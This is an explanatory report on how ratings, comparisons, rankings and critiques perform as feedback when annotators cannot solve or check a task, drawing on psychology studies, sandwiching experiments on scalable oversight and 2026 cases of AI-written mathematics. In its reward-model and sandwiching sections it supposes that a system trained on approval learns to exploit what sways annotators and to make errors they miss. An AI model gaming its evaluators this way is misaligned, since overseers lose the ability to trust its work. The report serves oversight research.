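# Ratings, comparisons and written critiques as feedback on tasks the annotator cannot solve

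## The feedback formats and what makes a task hard to judge

Developers of AI systems depend on feedback to train a system, by rewarding the answers that people or other models judged good, and to evaluate it, by counting how often its answers are judged better than others. An annotator is a person who gives this feedback, and an AI judge is a model that gives it instead. An annotator can usually tell whether a polite email or a summary of a short article is good. But current systems also write long proofs, large programs and reports full of factual claims, which the annotator often could not have produced herself and may be unable to judge as right or wrong. How useful is her feedback then, and does its form matter?

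### Four formats, one example

An annotator might be given two forty-page proofs of the same theorem. Proof A is correct, but Proof B makes an error in Lemma 9, an intermediate result, by dividing by a quantity that can be zero, and everything after it depends on that step. The annotator earned a mathematics degree some years ago and could not have written either proof.

A **pointwise rating** is a score for one answer on its own. For example, an annotator reads Proof A and gives it 5 out of 7, then reads Proof B, perhaps on another day, and gives it 6 because it is better written. On a scale with only two values, correct and incorrect, she may well mark both proofs correct.

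In a **pairwise comparison**, the annotator chooses the better of two answers to the same task. If she picks proof B over proof A, her choice doesn't show how good either proof is, because she would have to pick one even if both were excellent or both were hopeless.

A **ranking** is an ordering of three or more answers to the same task. A third proof, C, is sound except for a small gap that one more line would close, so the true order is A, C, B. The annotator ranks them B, A, C because the gap in C is the only flaw she noticed. Of the three comparisons in her ranking, only A above C is right.

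A **critique** is written feedback on what is wrong or right in an answer, with or without a verdict. Her critique of Proof B might read, "Clear and well organised, though the notation in section 3 takes some getting used to." This is true but doesn't help anyone judge whether the proof is correct. A sharper reader would write, "Lemma 9 divides by the length of v, and nothing rules out v = 0." Anyone with the proof can then check Lemma 9. With only a score or a choice, the next reader wouldn't know where to look.

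*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) uses "critique" more narrowly, to mean a written analysis of two candidate answers that also gives the critic's own final answer. Writing a critique in this sense is partly an attempt to solve the task.

### Solving, checking, and neither

How hard a task is to judge depends on who is judging. A specialist who could have proved the theorem herself can compare A and B with her own argument. A graduate student might never have found the idea behind Proof A and still be able to follow every line. She cannot solve the task, but she can check an answer, and she would question Lemma 9. The annotator in the example can neither solve the task nor check an answer, so she cannot tell whether the quantity in Lemma 9 can be zero.

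Here, a hard task is one that the annotator cannot solve unaided. This covers both the student and the lost reader, and a result about one need not hold for the other. The distinction also depends on time, since a student with ten minutes to read forty pages is in practice a lost reader. Accepting a proof takes more checking than rejecting one, because the student can reject Proof B after finding one bad line but has to satisfy herself about every line of Proof A to accept it.

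One assumption behind much of how developers collect feedback is that checking is easier than solving. Wen and colleagues call this the principle behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a system on people's judgements. They extend it by proposing that judging a critique is easier than writing one, because the critic has already picked out the key steps of, say, a long proof.

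The other assumption is that comparing is easier than scoring. This is intuitive, because a strict annotator and a lenient one will give different scores to the same proof but may still agree on which of two is better. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) accept that comparisons can be easier to obtain in many domains, but name three where they remain difficult: long factual texts, advanced code and mathematics. An annotator who does not know a program's syntax may judge it by its style, and one who faces a long list of factual claims can easily miss the single false one. Similarly, seeing proofs A and B side by side does not help a reader who cannot see what is wrong with Lemma 9.

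### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement is how often annotators give the same judgement, and accuracy is how often their judgements match the true answer or the true order. Suppose ten annotators compare Proof A with Proof B, and nine of them prefer B because it reads better. Of the 45 possible pairs of annotators, 36 made the same choice, so agreement is 80%. If A is in fact the better proof, only one annotator is right and accuracy is 10%.

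Papers sometimes use "agreement" to mean accuracy. Findeis and colleagues, for example, report "agreement" with ground-truth annotations, which they explain equals accuracy at predicting the correct order of each pair. Agreement among annotators is a different measure, and the only one of the two that anyone can compute when the truth is unknown.

Labels can be wrong because of noise, which is random error that averages out over many labels, or bias, which is error in a constant direction and does not average out. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of picking the right proof, one label is barely better than a coin toss, but the majority of 101 annotators is right about 98% of the time. If the polish of Proof B lowers that chance to 40%, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding annotators makes a wrong majority more likely. Two annotators agree 52% of the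 time in both cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so their agreement rate cannot be used to tell the two cases apart.

### From comparisons to strengths

To turn many comparisons into one scale, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item *i* a single strength *s<sub>i</sub>*. The probability that A wins a comparison with B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

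P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If two answers have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the stronger answer a 1 / (1 + 0.37) chance, or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. So if A is 1 above C and C is 1 above B, the model predicts that A beats B about 88% of the time, even if nobody compared the two. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, which can produce a fairly reliable ranking from thousands of unreliable labels.

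However, a strength in this formula measures a response's tendency to win with the people who compared it, and nothing in the formula accounts for whether the response is correct. Fitting the formula to the choices of the ten annotators above, nine of whom chose the flawed proof, puts B's strength about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) above A's.

Developers use ratings or comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts how an annotator would judge a new answer. The model learns to output the score if it is trained on ratings, while on comparisons it learns to give each answer a number such that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices. Developers then train the AI system to produce answers that get high numbers from the reward model, so the system learns to aim partly for whatever swayed the annotators, good or bad.

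### Studying tasks beyond the judge

A researcher needs to know the correct answer to mark an annotator's judgement right or wrong, but that answer isn't available for a task that nobody can check. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same difficulty for every method of supervising very capable systems, because people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks for which they would need the method. Researchers therefore use substitute tasks that the annotator cannot solve but someone else can.

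Ajeya Cotra proposed the best-known design, sandwiching, in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experiment. The model sits between experts, who have all the skills the task needs, and non-experts, who lack some that the model has. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts mark the result only after the non-experts believe they have succeeded and stop. The researchers hope to find a method that consistently works on the first attempt, so that people could one day trust it where no experts are available.

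Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by having participants chat with the model rather than retrain it, and by using answer keys instead of experts. The tasks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions up to professional level, and QuALITY, which has questions about stories of some 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions each. With the model's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

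Those figures leave out one participant per task. On MMLU, that person scored 84% unaided, while the other four scored 57%. On QuALITY, the scores were 89% and 49%. Both also outscored the model, which violated the premise of the design, so the researchers dropped them. Everyone had the same questions and time limits, but the task was not hard for one person in five. The experiment is small, and its participants answered questions rather than rating, comparing or critiquing anything, so it is better evidence that the design is workable than evidence about any feedback format.

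In later work, Wen and colleagues chose tasks on which their annotators were weak judges, meaning that they did worse on the task than the model they were judging. On reading questions from a Chinese test for students of English, the annotators alone got 34% right, while the larger of the two models got 66%. A small AI model can also be a weak judge. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) classifies weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers train a larger model on the imperfect labels of a smaller one, as a sandwiching method.

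Researchers can also plant the errors themselves. Findeis and colleagues had a model write two long factual answers to each question, then put mistakes into one of them by hand. Three human annotators compared the answers in each pair. They called a tie 18% of the time. When they chose an answer, they were correct 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

All these stand-ins are easier for the judge than tasks the annotator cannot solve, or at least different from them. A reader given five minutes for a story would manage well with thirty. A small model may fail where a person would not, so a result about AI judges is only weak evidence about people. Researchers plant the mistakes they think of, whereas a system trained on annotators' approval may come to make more of the mistakes that annotators miss.

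### Output that few people can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two relied. Accounts differ on who caught the error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

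Even specialists can judge only a small part of the material. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Poor writing makes the job harder. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior academic who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Bad prose could therefore get a correct proof rejected, the opposite of the running example, where good prose helped a wrong proof. The article's author also consulted an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. Without an independent check of that result,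 nobody can tell whether the verdict was right.

About 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This lets a mathematician trust a proof that she could neither write nor follow. The extreme case is the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the AI model Claude and announced on 20 November 2026. Within a day, independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that the steps are valid, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes. They expect to spend months working out what the ideas are.

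A machine check covers only the Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one. So a person still has to compare the formal statement with the prose, and can get that comparison wrong. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

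More than half of the main results have no Lean version. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still awaiting verification at the end of November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported that Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work the proof simplifies, told the Financial Times he did not know whether anyone understood it.

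## Whether comparing is easier than scoring

Comparing answers could be easier than scoring them because it takes less time and effort, or because annotators make fewer mistakes. Neither implies the other, and both depend on what the annotator can see in the answers.

### What each judgement demands

To score Proof B from 1 to 7, the annotator reads it and forms an impression of how good it is. She then has to turn that impression into a number, which requires some idea of how a 5 differs from a 6. She also has to keep that idea fixed across several days of scoring. If she gets stricter during the week, a proof that would have earned a 6 on Monday gets a 5 on Friday.

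To compare the two proofs, the annotator forms an impression of each and picks the one that seems better, without having to know what a score of 5 means. If she is in a strict mood, she judges both proofs strictly, so the effect cancels out. But she has to remember the first proof while she reads the second, and she may have to weigh different strengths, such as a clear argument with a small gap against a complete one that is hard to follow. With two forty-page proofs, that could well be more work than scoring one.

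A verdict of correct or incorrect depends less on the annotator's private scale than a score from 1 to 7 does, because mathematics fixes what counts as a correct proof. The amount of doubt she tolerates before marking a proof incorrect can still drift. Replacing these verdicts with comparisons therefore removes less scale error than replacing scores would.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), gave the classic mathematical account of comparing. He started from the fact that people contradict themselves when they judge the same pair twice. He inferred that the impression an item makes isn't fixed, and varies around a most common value. On each occasion the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. This gives his law:

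s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> = x<sub>AB</sub> √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2rσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>)

Here s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are the most common impressions of the two items, σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub> are how widely the impressions vary, and r is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgement. x<sub>AB</sub> is calculated from how often A wins. It is 0 if A wins half the time and 1 if A wins about 84% of the time. The square root is the spread of the difference between the two impressions. As Thurstone noted, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both items. This raises r and reduces the spread of the difference, so the better item wins more often.

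Suppose that proof A is better than proof B by 1 unit, that an annotator's impression of each proof has a random error with a standard deviation of about 1 unit, and that strictness varies between annotators, also with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If one annotator compares the proofs, her strictness cancels out and she picks A 76% of the time. If two annotators score one proof each, the difference in their strictness remains, and A gets the higher score only 69% of the time. If the annotators can hardly judge proofs, so that the error in each impression is 5 units instead of 1, comparing gives the right order 55.6% of the time and scoring 55.5%. Comparing still removes the error from strictness, but that error is now a tiny part of the total.

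This example assumes that errors are random. If good prose makes every annotator overrate Proof B by 2 units, the error affects only one side of the comparison, so it doesn't cancel, and most annotators pick the wrong proof.

Thurstone didn't rely on the cancellation. He pointed out that an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which lowers r. He thought it safe to set r to zero for complex specimens such as handwriting or children's drawings. With r at zero, the variation in both impressions enters the comparison in full. Thurstone's law is a method for turning choices into distances on a scale, and it doesn't imply that people compare better than they score. That claim needs its own evidence, although people who favour comparisons in education often cite Thurstone for it.

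### Naming tones and lines

Some of that evidence comes from a simple kind of scoring called absolute identification. A participant hears one tone from a known set, say ten tones of rising pitch, and has to name its place in the set. Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), reviewed decades of these experiments and found that people are bad at the task even when they can tell any two neighbouring tones apart without error.

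Psychologists measure this performance in bits. Naming two equally likely tones perfectly corresponds to one bit, four tones to two bits, and eight to three. In some experiments, the limit was 2.3 bits for pitch, equivalent to naming about five tones perfectly, and 1.7 bits for the saltiness of a solution, or about three levels. People do better with some attributes, such as colour and the angle of a line, but adding items to the set soon stops adding information. Spacing the items further apart hardly helps once people can distinguish neighbours, and practice usually brings only small gains.

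The labels also depend on the order of the items. When a loud tone follows a soft one, participants tend to judge it softer than it is, because their answers shift towards the previous item. Items from further back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction. If the same happens with proofs, the score for Proof B depends partly on which proof the annotator read just before it.

Researchers still dispute why this happens. Stewart and colleagues proposed that people have no lasting internal scale, and that they judge each item by its difference from the previous one, together with whatever they learned about the previous item's true label. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested this idea using lines of eight different lengths, asking participants how many steps longer or shorter each line was than the one before. Participants did this poorly,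 and their pattern of errors differed from the pattern in ordinary identification. Guest and colleagues concluded that people more likely match each line against remembered examples. Their result also suggests that comparing may have an advantage only when people judge which of two items is greater, since judging the size of the difference is also hard.

Whichever explanation is right, the items in these experiments differ in only one respect, and participants clearly perceive the difference when two items are side by side but have difficulty choosing the label. The annotator with the two proofs also has this difficulty, but her main problem is that she does not notice the flaw in Lemma 9.

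### Seven tasks, scored and compared

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the two formats on more varied material. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with 100 people in each experiment, and paid each person 20 cents. They randomly assigned people either to give each item a number or to see the items in pairs and choose the one with the higher value. People judged distances between American cities, areas of circles, pitches of piano notes, ages of people in photographs, numbers of misspelled words in paragraphs, the relevance of image search results, and the quality of advertising taglines.

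To measure both formats the same way, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons. If a person estimated one distance at 900 miles and the next at 700, the researchers counted this as choosing the first. They counted a tie as half an error. Five of the tasks had true answers. The relevance and tagline tasks had none, so their "error" measures how often people disagreed with each other rather than how often they were wrong.

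| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Search relevance (disagreement) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
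| Taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing had a lower error than scoring in all seven tasks, by between 2 points (taglines) and 29 points (city distances). It was also faster in all seven, but the times cover the whole task, and a pair of items needs two scores but only one comparison. If each item appeared in only one pair, people who compared gave half as many answers, which alone would roughly account for the time saved on circles, notes and ages. On city distances and spelling, scoring took more than three and a half times as long as comparing, so each comparison must also have taken less time than each score.

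Consistent strictness or leniency can't explain why scoring had a higher error than direct comparison. Each converted comparison used two scores that the same person gave one after the other. A person who overestimates every distance by 30% still puts the distances in the right order, so a consistent bias doesn't change the result of a converted comparison any more than it changes a direct one.

Processing data cannot add information to it, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. If people compared two distances by silently estimating each and picking the larger, a researcher could do the same with their written estimates and get equally good comparisons. The direct comparisons were better, so Shah and colleagues concluded that people don't compare by scoring first. People may instead look directly for a difference. Or they may form an impression of each distance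 but introduce error when they convert it to miles. Someone can feel sure that one pair of cities is further apart and still have to guess at both numbers. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because no participant did both versions of a task.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested whether the two formats produce different choices. They used data from six of the experiments, all except the circles, with 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted from scores. For each pair of items, they measured how much the winning rates differed between the two sets, then compared these differences with those in randomly shuffled data. A gap as large as the real one would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. This is good evidence that ordering people's scores doesn't reproduce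 the comparisons people make. But the test covers all six tasks together, so it doesn't show a difference for each one, and it can't show which format is more accurate.

### Counting spelling mistakes

Comparing took people's judgements of city distances from nearly useless to fairly good, but it hardly helped with spelling. People chose the wrong paragraph 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 6-point gap between the formats could also be partly luck, since there were only eight paragraphs and about fifty people in each group.

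The two tasks differ in what people knew. Only people in the United States could take part in the distance task, and most Americans have a rough mental map of their country. They knew something about the distances that they couldn't express well in miles, and a comparison let them use it. The hard part of the spelling task is noticing the mistakes, since counting a few of them is easy. A person who reads past a misspelled word misses it whether she is counting mistakes or comparing two paragraphs.

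Of the seven tasks, this one is most like checking a proof, since the errors are scattered through a text and the reader has to find them. It is an imperfect stand-in because workers from any country could take part. Some may not have known the spellings, while others may have known them but skimmed because the pay was 20 cents, and the error rates can't distinguish the two. Ties may also have added to the error when scoring, because each tie counted as half an error and a person who finds only a few mistakes can easily give two paragraphs in a row the same count.

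Comparing made the spelling task easier to complete, and people finished in under two and a half minutes instead of almost nine. Their choices were still not much better than guesses, so the time saving could mislead a developer who looked only at speed.

### Judges who never studied the subject

In comparative judgement, a method of educational assessment, judges choose the better of two students' scripts, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a ranking. Its supporters use it for qualities that are hard to write a mark scheme for. Cambridge Assessment's *The problem solving problem* describes a trial in which examiners wrote an exam paper in mathematical problem solving for 750 pupils aged 14 to 15, and assessors both marked and compared the scripts. Jones and Inglis (2015), in *The problem of assessing problem solving*, reported that the comparisons were reliable and valid.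 Such assessors know the mathematics and lack only a good scale, so they are more like the Americans judging distances than the reader who could not follow Proof B.

In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (2014), Jones and Alcock included judges who could not have answered the test question themselves. The question gave first-year mathematics students fifteen minutes to explain the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of an unusual function of two variables. Three groups then compared 168 of the scripts in pairs, choosing the one in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding. The experts were mathematics lecturers and postgraduates, the peers were 193 of the students, and the novices were nine social science postgraduates who had never taken a calculus course. The novices prepared by receiving the question a week ahead, attending a demonstration workshop of about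 30 minutes, and putting three student answers in order.

The researchers built a scale from each group's choices. When they split the experts into two halves, the two scales correlated at 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The peers' scale correlated with the experts' at 0.77, and the novices' at 0.64, which was higher than the researchers had predicted. If the scores follow a bell curve, the novices' scale put about 72% of random pairs in the same order as the experts' scale, and the peers' scale about 78%. The novices' scale combined 1,217 comparisons, about fourteen for each script, and one novice's choice would be less accurate.

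The novices, who knew no calculus, justified their choices in interviews only by presentation, such as the order of the argument or the clarity of a diagram. One said they didn't "really understand the maths". The experts also talked about the mathematics, as did the peers to a lesser extent. The file size of each scanned page, a rough measure of length, correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' order and the novices'. First-year students who understand continuity apparently tend to write fuller and neater answers about it, so someone who judges only neatness gets many pairs right. This link may not hold in other material. In the running example it is reversed, because the flawed proof is better written.

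The novices were also very consistent. They scored 0.97 on a standard index of how reliably a group's choices separate the scripts, which has a maximum of 1, while the two halves of the experts scored 0.93 and 0.89. Someone who saw only this index, and not the experts' order, would have trusted the novices most. *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) illustrates the same danger with assessors who count the words in each answer. They would agree almost perfectly, but the count would be a poor measure of quality.

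Comparing cannot cancel some of the errors in the peers' choices. One student complained that at least half of the scripts they had read wrongly called the function continuous everywhere, and worried that people who believed this would mark the right answer wrong. If most judges share the mistake, they will tend to prefer scripts that contain it. The system also showed students their own script next to someone else's 29 times, and the student chose their own every time. The researchers removed these comparisons from the data.

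Jones and Alcock didn't ask anyone to score the scripts, so their experiment can't show that novices compare better than they score. Jones and Wheadon tested both formats in *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*. They randomly divided 157 pupils aged 13 to 15, from three schools, into two groups. One group compared 24 answers to a question on fractions, and the other rated the same answers on a slider from 0 ("could not be worse") to 100 ("could not be better"). The scale built from the pupils' comparisons correlated at 0.85 with the experts' comparisons, while the pupils' average ratings correlated at 0.07 with an expert's ratings. Correlations between schools ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for comparisons and from −0.28 to 0.39 for ratings.

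Comparing did so much better than scoring here that the result calls for caution. Each answer received about 75 ratings, so the strictness of any one pupil would largely average out. If each rating had correlated with true quality at only 0.2, with independent errors, the average of 75 would have correlated at about 0.87. The ratings must have carried almost no information, even though pupils of the same age compared the same answers well. Students usually score each other far more accurately than this. In an older review of peer assessment that Jones and Wheadon cite, students' marks correlated with their tutors' at 0.69 on average, and at 0.72 in studies where they gave an overall mark without written criteria.

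The slider had no description of anything between its two ends, so it may simply have been a bad way to collect ratings from teenagers. Jones and Wheadon say they didn't intend the experiment as a contest between the two approaches and wouldn't recommend their rating condition for practical use. Wheadon also worked for No More Marking, the company whose website the pupils used for both tasks. The pupils were also unlike annotators who can't solve the task, because they had studied fractions and each had a strip of paper with the fractions in the correct order.

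The two school experiments fit the results from Mechanical Turk. Pupils who know some mathematics can recognise the better answer without being able to give it a sensible number, so comparing can remove a great deal of error from using a scale. Novices can compare scripts too, but they judge by what they can see, such as neatness. Their ranking will be roughly right if neatness is correlated with understanding, but otherwise comparing won't correct it, because they still don't know what makes an answer right.

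## How far annotators agree under each format

The novices in the calculus experiment showed that agreement can be high for bad reasons. Researchers still usually report agreement because nobody has an answer key for a research report or a new research idea. Agreement depends on how many options annotators have, how the researchers count ties, and how much the answers differ in quality, so two studies can report very different agreement even if their annotators are equally good.

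### Correcting for chance

Suppose two annotators each mark 100 proofs as correct or incorrect, and each marks 90 of them correct. They agree on 84 proofs, 82 that both mark correct and 2 that both mark incorrect. This sounds good, but two people who handed out 90 "correct" marks at random would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

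κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The two annotators have a kappa of (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If they instead compare 100 pairs of proofs and each picks the left-hand proof half the time, chance agreement is only 50%, and the same 84% agreement gives a kappa of 0.68.

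One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of items. Two annotators who each judge 90% of proofs correctly, with independent errors, agree on 82% of proofs whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the proofs are correct, but 0.39 if nine in ten are.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators by averaging agreement over all pairs of them. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can weight disagreements by size, so a 4 against a 5 counts much less than a 1 against a 5. This makes it suitable for ratings, where annotators often differ by one point and rarely by four.

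### Translations, rated and compared

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected ratings and comparisons of the same translations. They used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two machine translations into English that were similar in length but differed in quality by an automatic measure. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared them in pairs, with the option of "no preference". All the students were fluent in both languages, so this was not a hard task in the sense used in this report.

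The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, scoring it 5.69 on average against 4.8 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other and scoring long sentences with few but serious errors. Comparing was difficult when both translations were similar, or similarly bad.

The difference in effort hardly showed up in agreement, which the researchers measured with Krippendorff's alpha:

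| | Ratings | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different annotators, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Different annotators, after normalising | 0.28 | not possible |
| After also keeping only the more self-consistent annotators | 0.51 (8 of 16 people) | 0.39 (5 of 14 people) |
| After instead dropping the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Same annotator, judging the same item twice | 0.40 | 0.51 |

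Normalising scores was the only step that changed agreement between annotators by a statistically significant amount. Normalising means subtracting an annotator's average score from each of her scores and dividing the result by her standard deviation. If a strict annotator averages 2 and a lenient one averages 4, with the same spread, a 3 from the strict annotator counts the same as a 5 from the lenient one after normalising.

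Comparisons can't be normalised in this way because they contain no number to shift. Kreutzer and colleagues saw this as a disadvantage because an annotator's personal habits stay in the data, but normalising removes only strictness, which already cancels when one person compares two items. Differences in taste remain in both formats, such as when one annotator cares most about fluency and another about fidelity to the German. Alpha was 0.28 for normalised ratings and 0.24 for comparisons, and the researchers found no significant difference between them.

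Annotators repeated their own comparisons more consistently than their ratings (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The filtered figures are also hard to compare because Kreutzer and colleagues used different cut-offs for the two formats and kept different numbers of people.

When annotators cannot solve the task, filtering for those who are self-consistent would keep someone who reliably prefers the longer translation. Dropping disputed items raises agreement by making the remaining set easier, but on a hard task those items may be the ones a developer most needs to get right.

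### Captions with a wide gap between them

A more recent experiment favours comparisons over ratings. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people to do three tasks with ten questions each. They rated how well a caption matched its image from 1 to 5, chose which of two captioned images was the better match, and chose the better of two captions for the same image. To make the formats comparable, the researchers converted each person's ratings into comparisons, leaving out pairs that person had scored equally.

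| | Agreement between people | Cohen's kappa | Average quality gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings, converted to comparisons | 85% | 0.69 | about 1.4 points |
| Comparing two captioned images | 95% | 0.85 | 2.6 points |
| Comparing two captions for one image | 90% | 0.78 | 1.2 points |

The quality gap is the difference between two items' scores in an existing dataset of human ratings. For the rating task, the gap is calculated from the scores of its ten items and covers all 45 possible pairs. Captioned images that differ by 2.6 points on a five-point scale are easy to tell apart, so the 95% can't be fairly compared with the 85%. The captions for one image allow a fairer comparison because their gap was slightly smaller than in the rating task, and people still agreed more when comparing than when rating. Leaving out equal scores probably also raised the measured agreement for ratings,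 since people tend to give equal scores to items that are close in quality.

The evidence is still limited. In the comparison of captioned images, seven of the eight people gave identical answers to all ten questions, and the eighth differed on two. If that person had agreed with the others, kappa would have been 1. The captions were also short, and anyone could check them by looking at the picture.

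### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

Annotators could agree equally well under two formats and still express different preferences in each. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, and separately collected choices between pairs of the same answers. The order implied by the ratings did not match the direct choice in 58% of 500 comparisons by people and in 59.4% of about 42,000 by an AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo.

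These contradiction rates are a little lower than the 67% expected from guessing among three equally likely outcomes (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are equal). Tied ratings count as a contradiction when the comparison has a winner, and ties must have been common. About 80% of the answers scored 5, 6 or 7. Even if the scores were spread as evenly as this allows, two answers picked at random would tie more than a fifth of the time. Part of the 58% therefore comes from the coarseness of the scale.

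Another explanation, from Bansal and colleagues, is that annotators attend to different things in each format. Looking through individual cases, they found that people rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw both. This is plausible. An annotator who reads one answer about a historical event may have no reason to doubt the date in it, but if a second answer gives a different date, she knows that at least one is wrong. She can then choose the accurate answer if she knows the date or can look it up, but otherwise she can't tell which date is right.

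This account is based on a reading of examples. The researchers also found that annotators saw the contradictory pairs as closer in quality than the consistent ones. Random error alone would produce that pattern, because a small slip can reverse the order of two similar answers. The students who judged translations often contradicted themselves within a single format, so some contradiction between formats is to be expected even if people apply the same standards in both.

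The experiment doesn't show which format had higher agreement, because there is no obvious way to convert the measure used for ratings into the one used for comparisons. On average, a fourth annotator's rating differed by 1.08 points from the rounded average of three others. A fourth annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit for one-sided ties.

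### Experts on long reports

In newer studies, experts judge work that few people could produce quickly. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports written by AI systems. The 16 annotators all had at least a master's degree. Three of them judged each pair, and each had to choose one report. The recommended time was 10 to 15 minutes per pair.

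Two annotators made the same choice 71.4% of the time. With two options in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so Fleiss' kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.428. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) and for science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to how far readers can verify the claims in each field.

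Before annotation began, the researchers removed reports with evident factual errors and kept the two best for each question, so many pairs were probably close in quality, which lowers agreement. Other features of the study raise it. Annotators could pass on pairs outside their expertise. They also had to match the researchers' choices on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs before starting, and the researchers retrained anyone who later fell below that level on hidden test pairs. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect preferences the annotators learned from the researchers.

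### Experts on research ideas

Agreement was lower when experts judged untested ideas. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, asked 105 computer science researchers to compare research proposals written by AI systems. Each expert judged proposals on topics that matched their self-reported expertise, without looking anything up. On the 3,888 pairs that at least two experts judged, agreement was 56.8% for overall quality, 54.4% for novelty and 53.8% for feasibility. In small pilots with four experts each, agreement averaged 54% in biology and 56% in physics.

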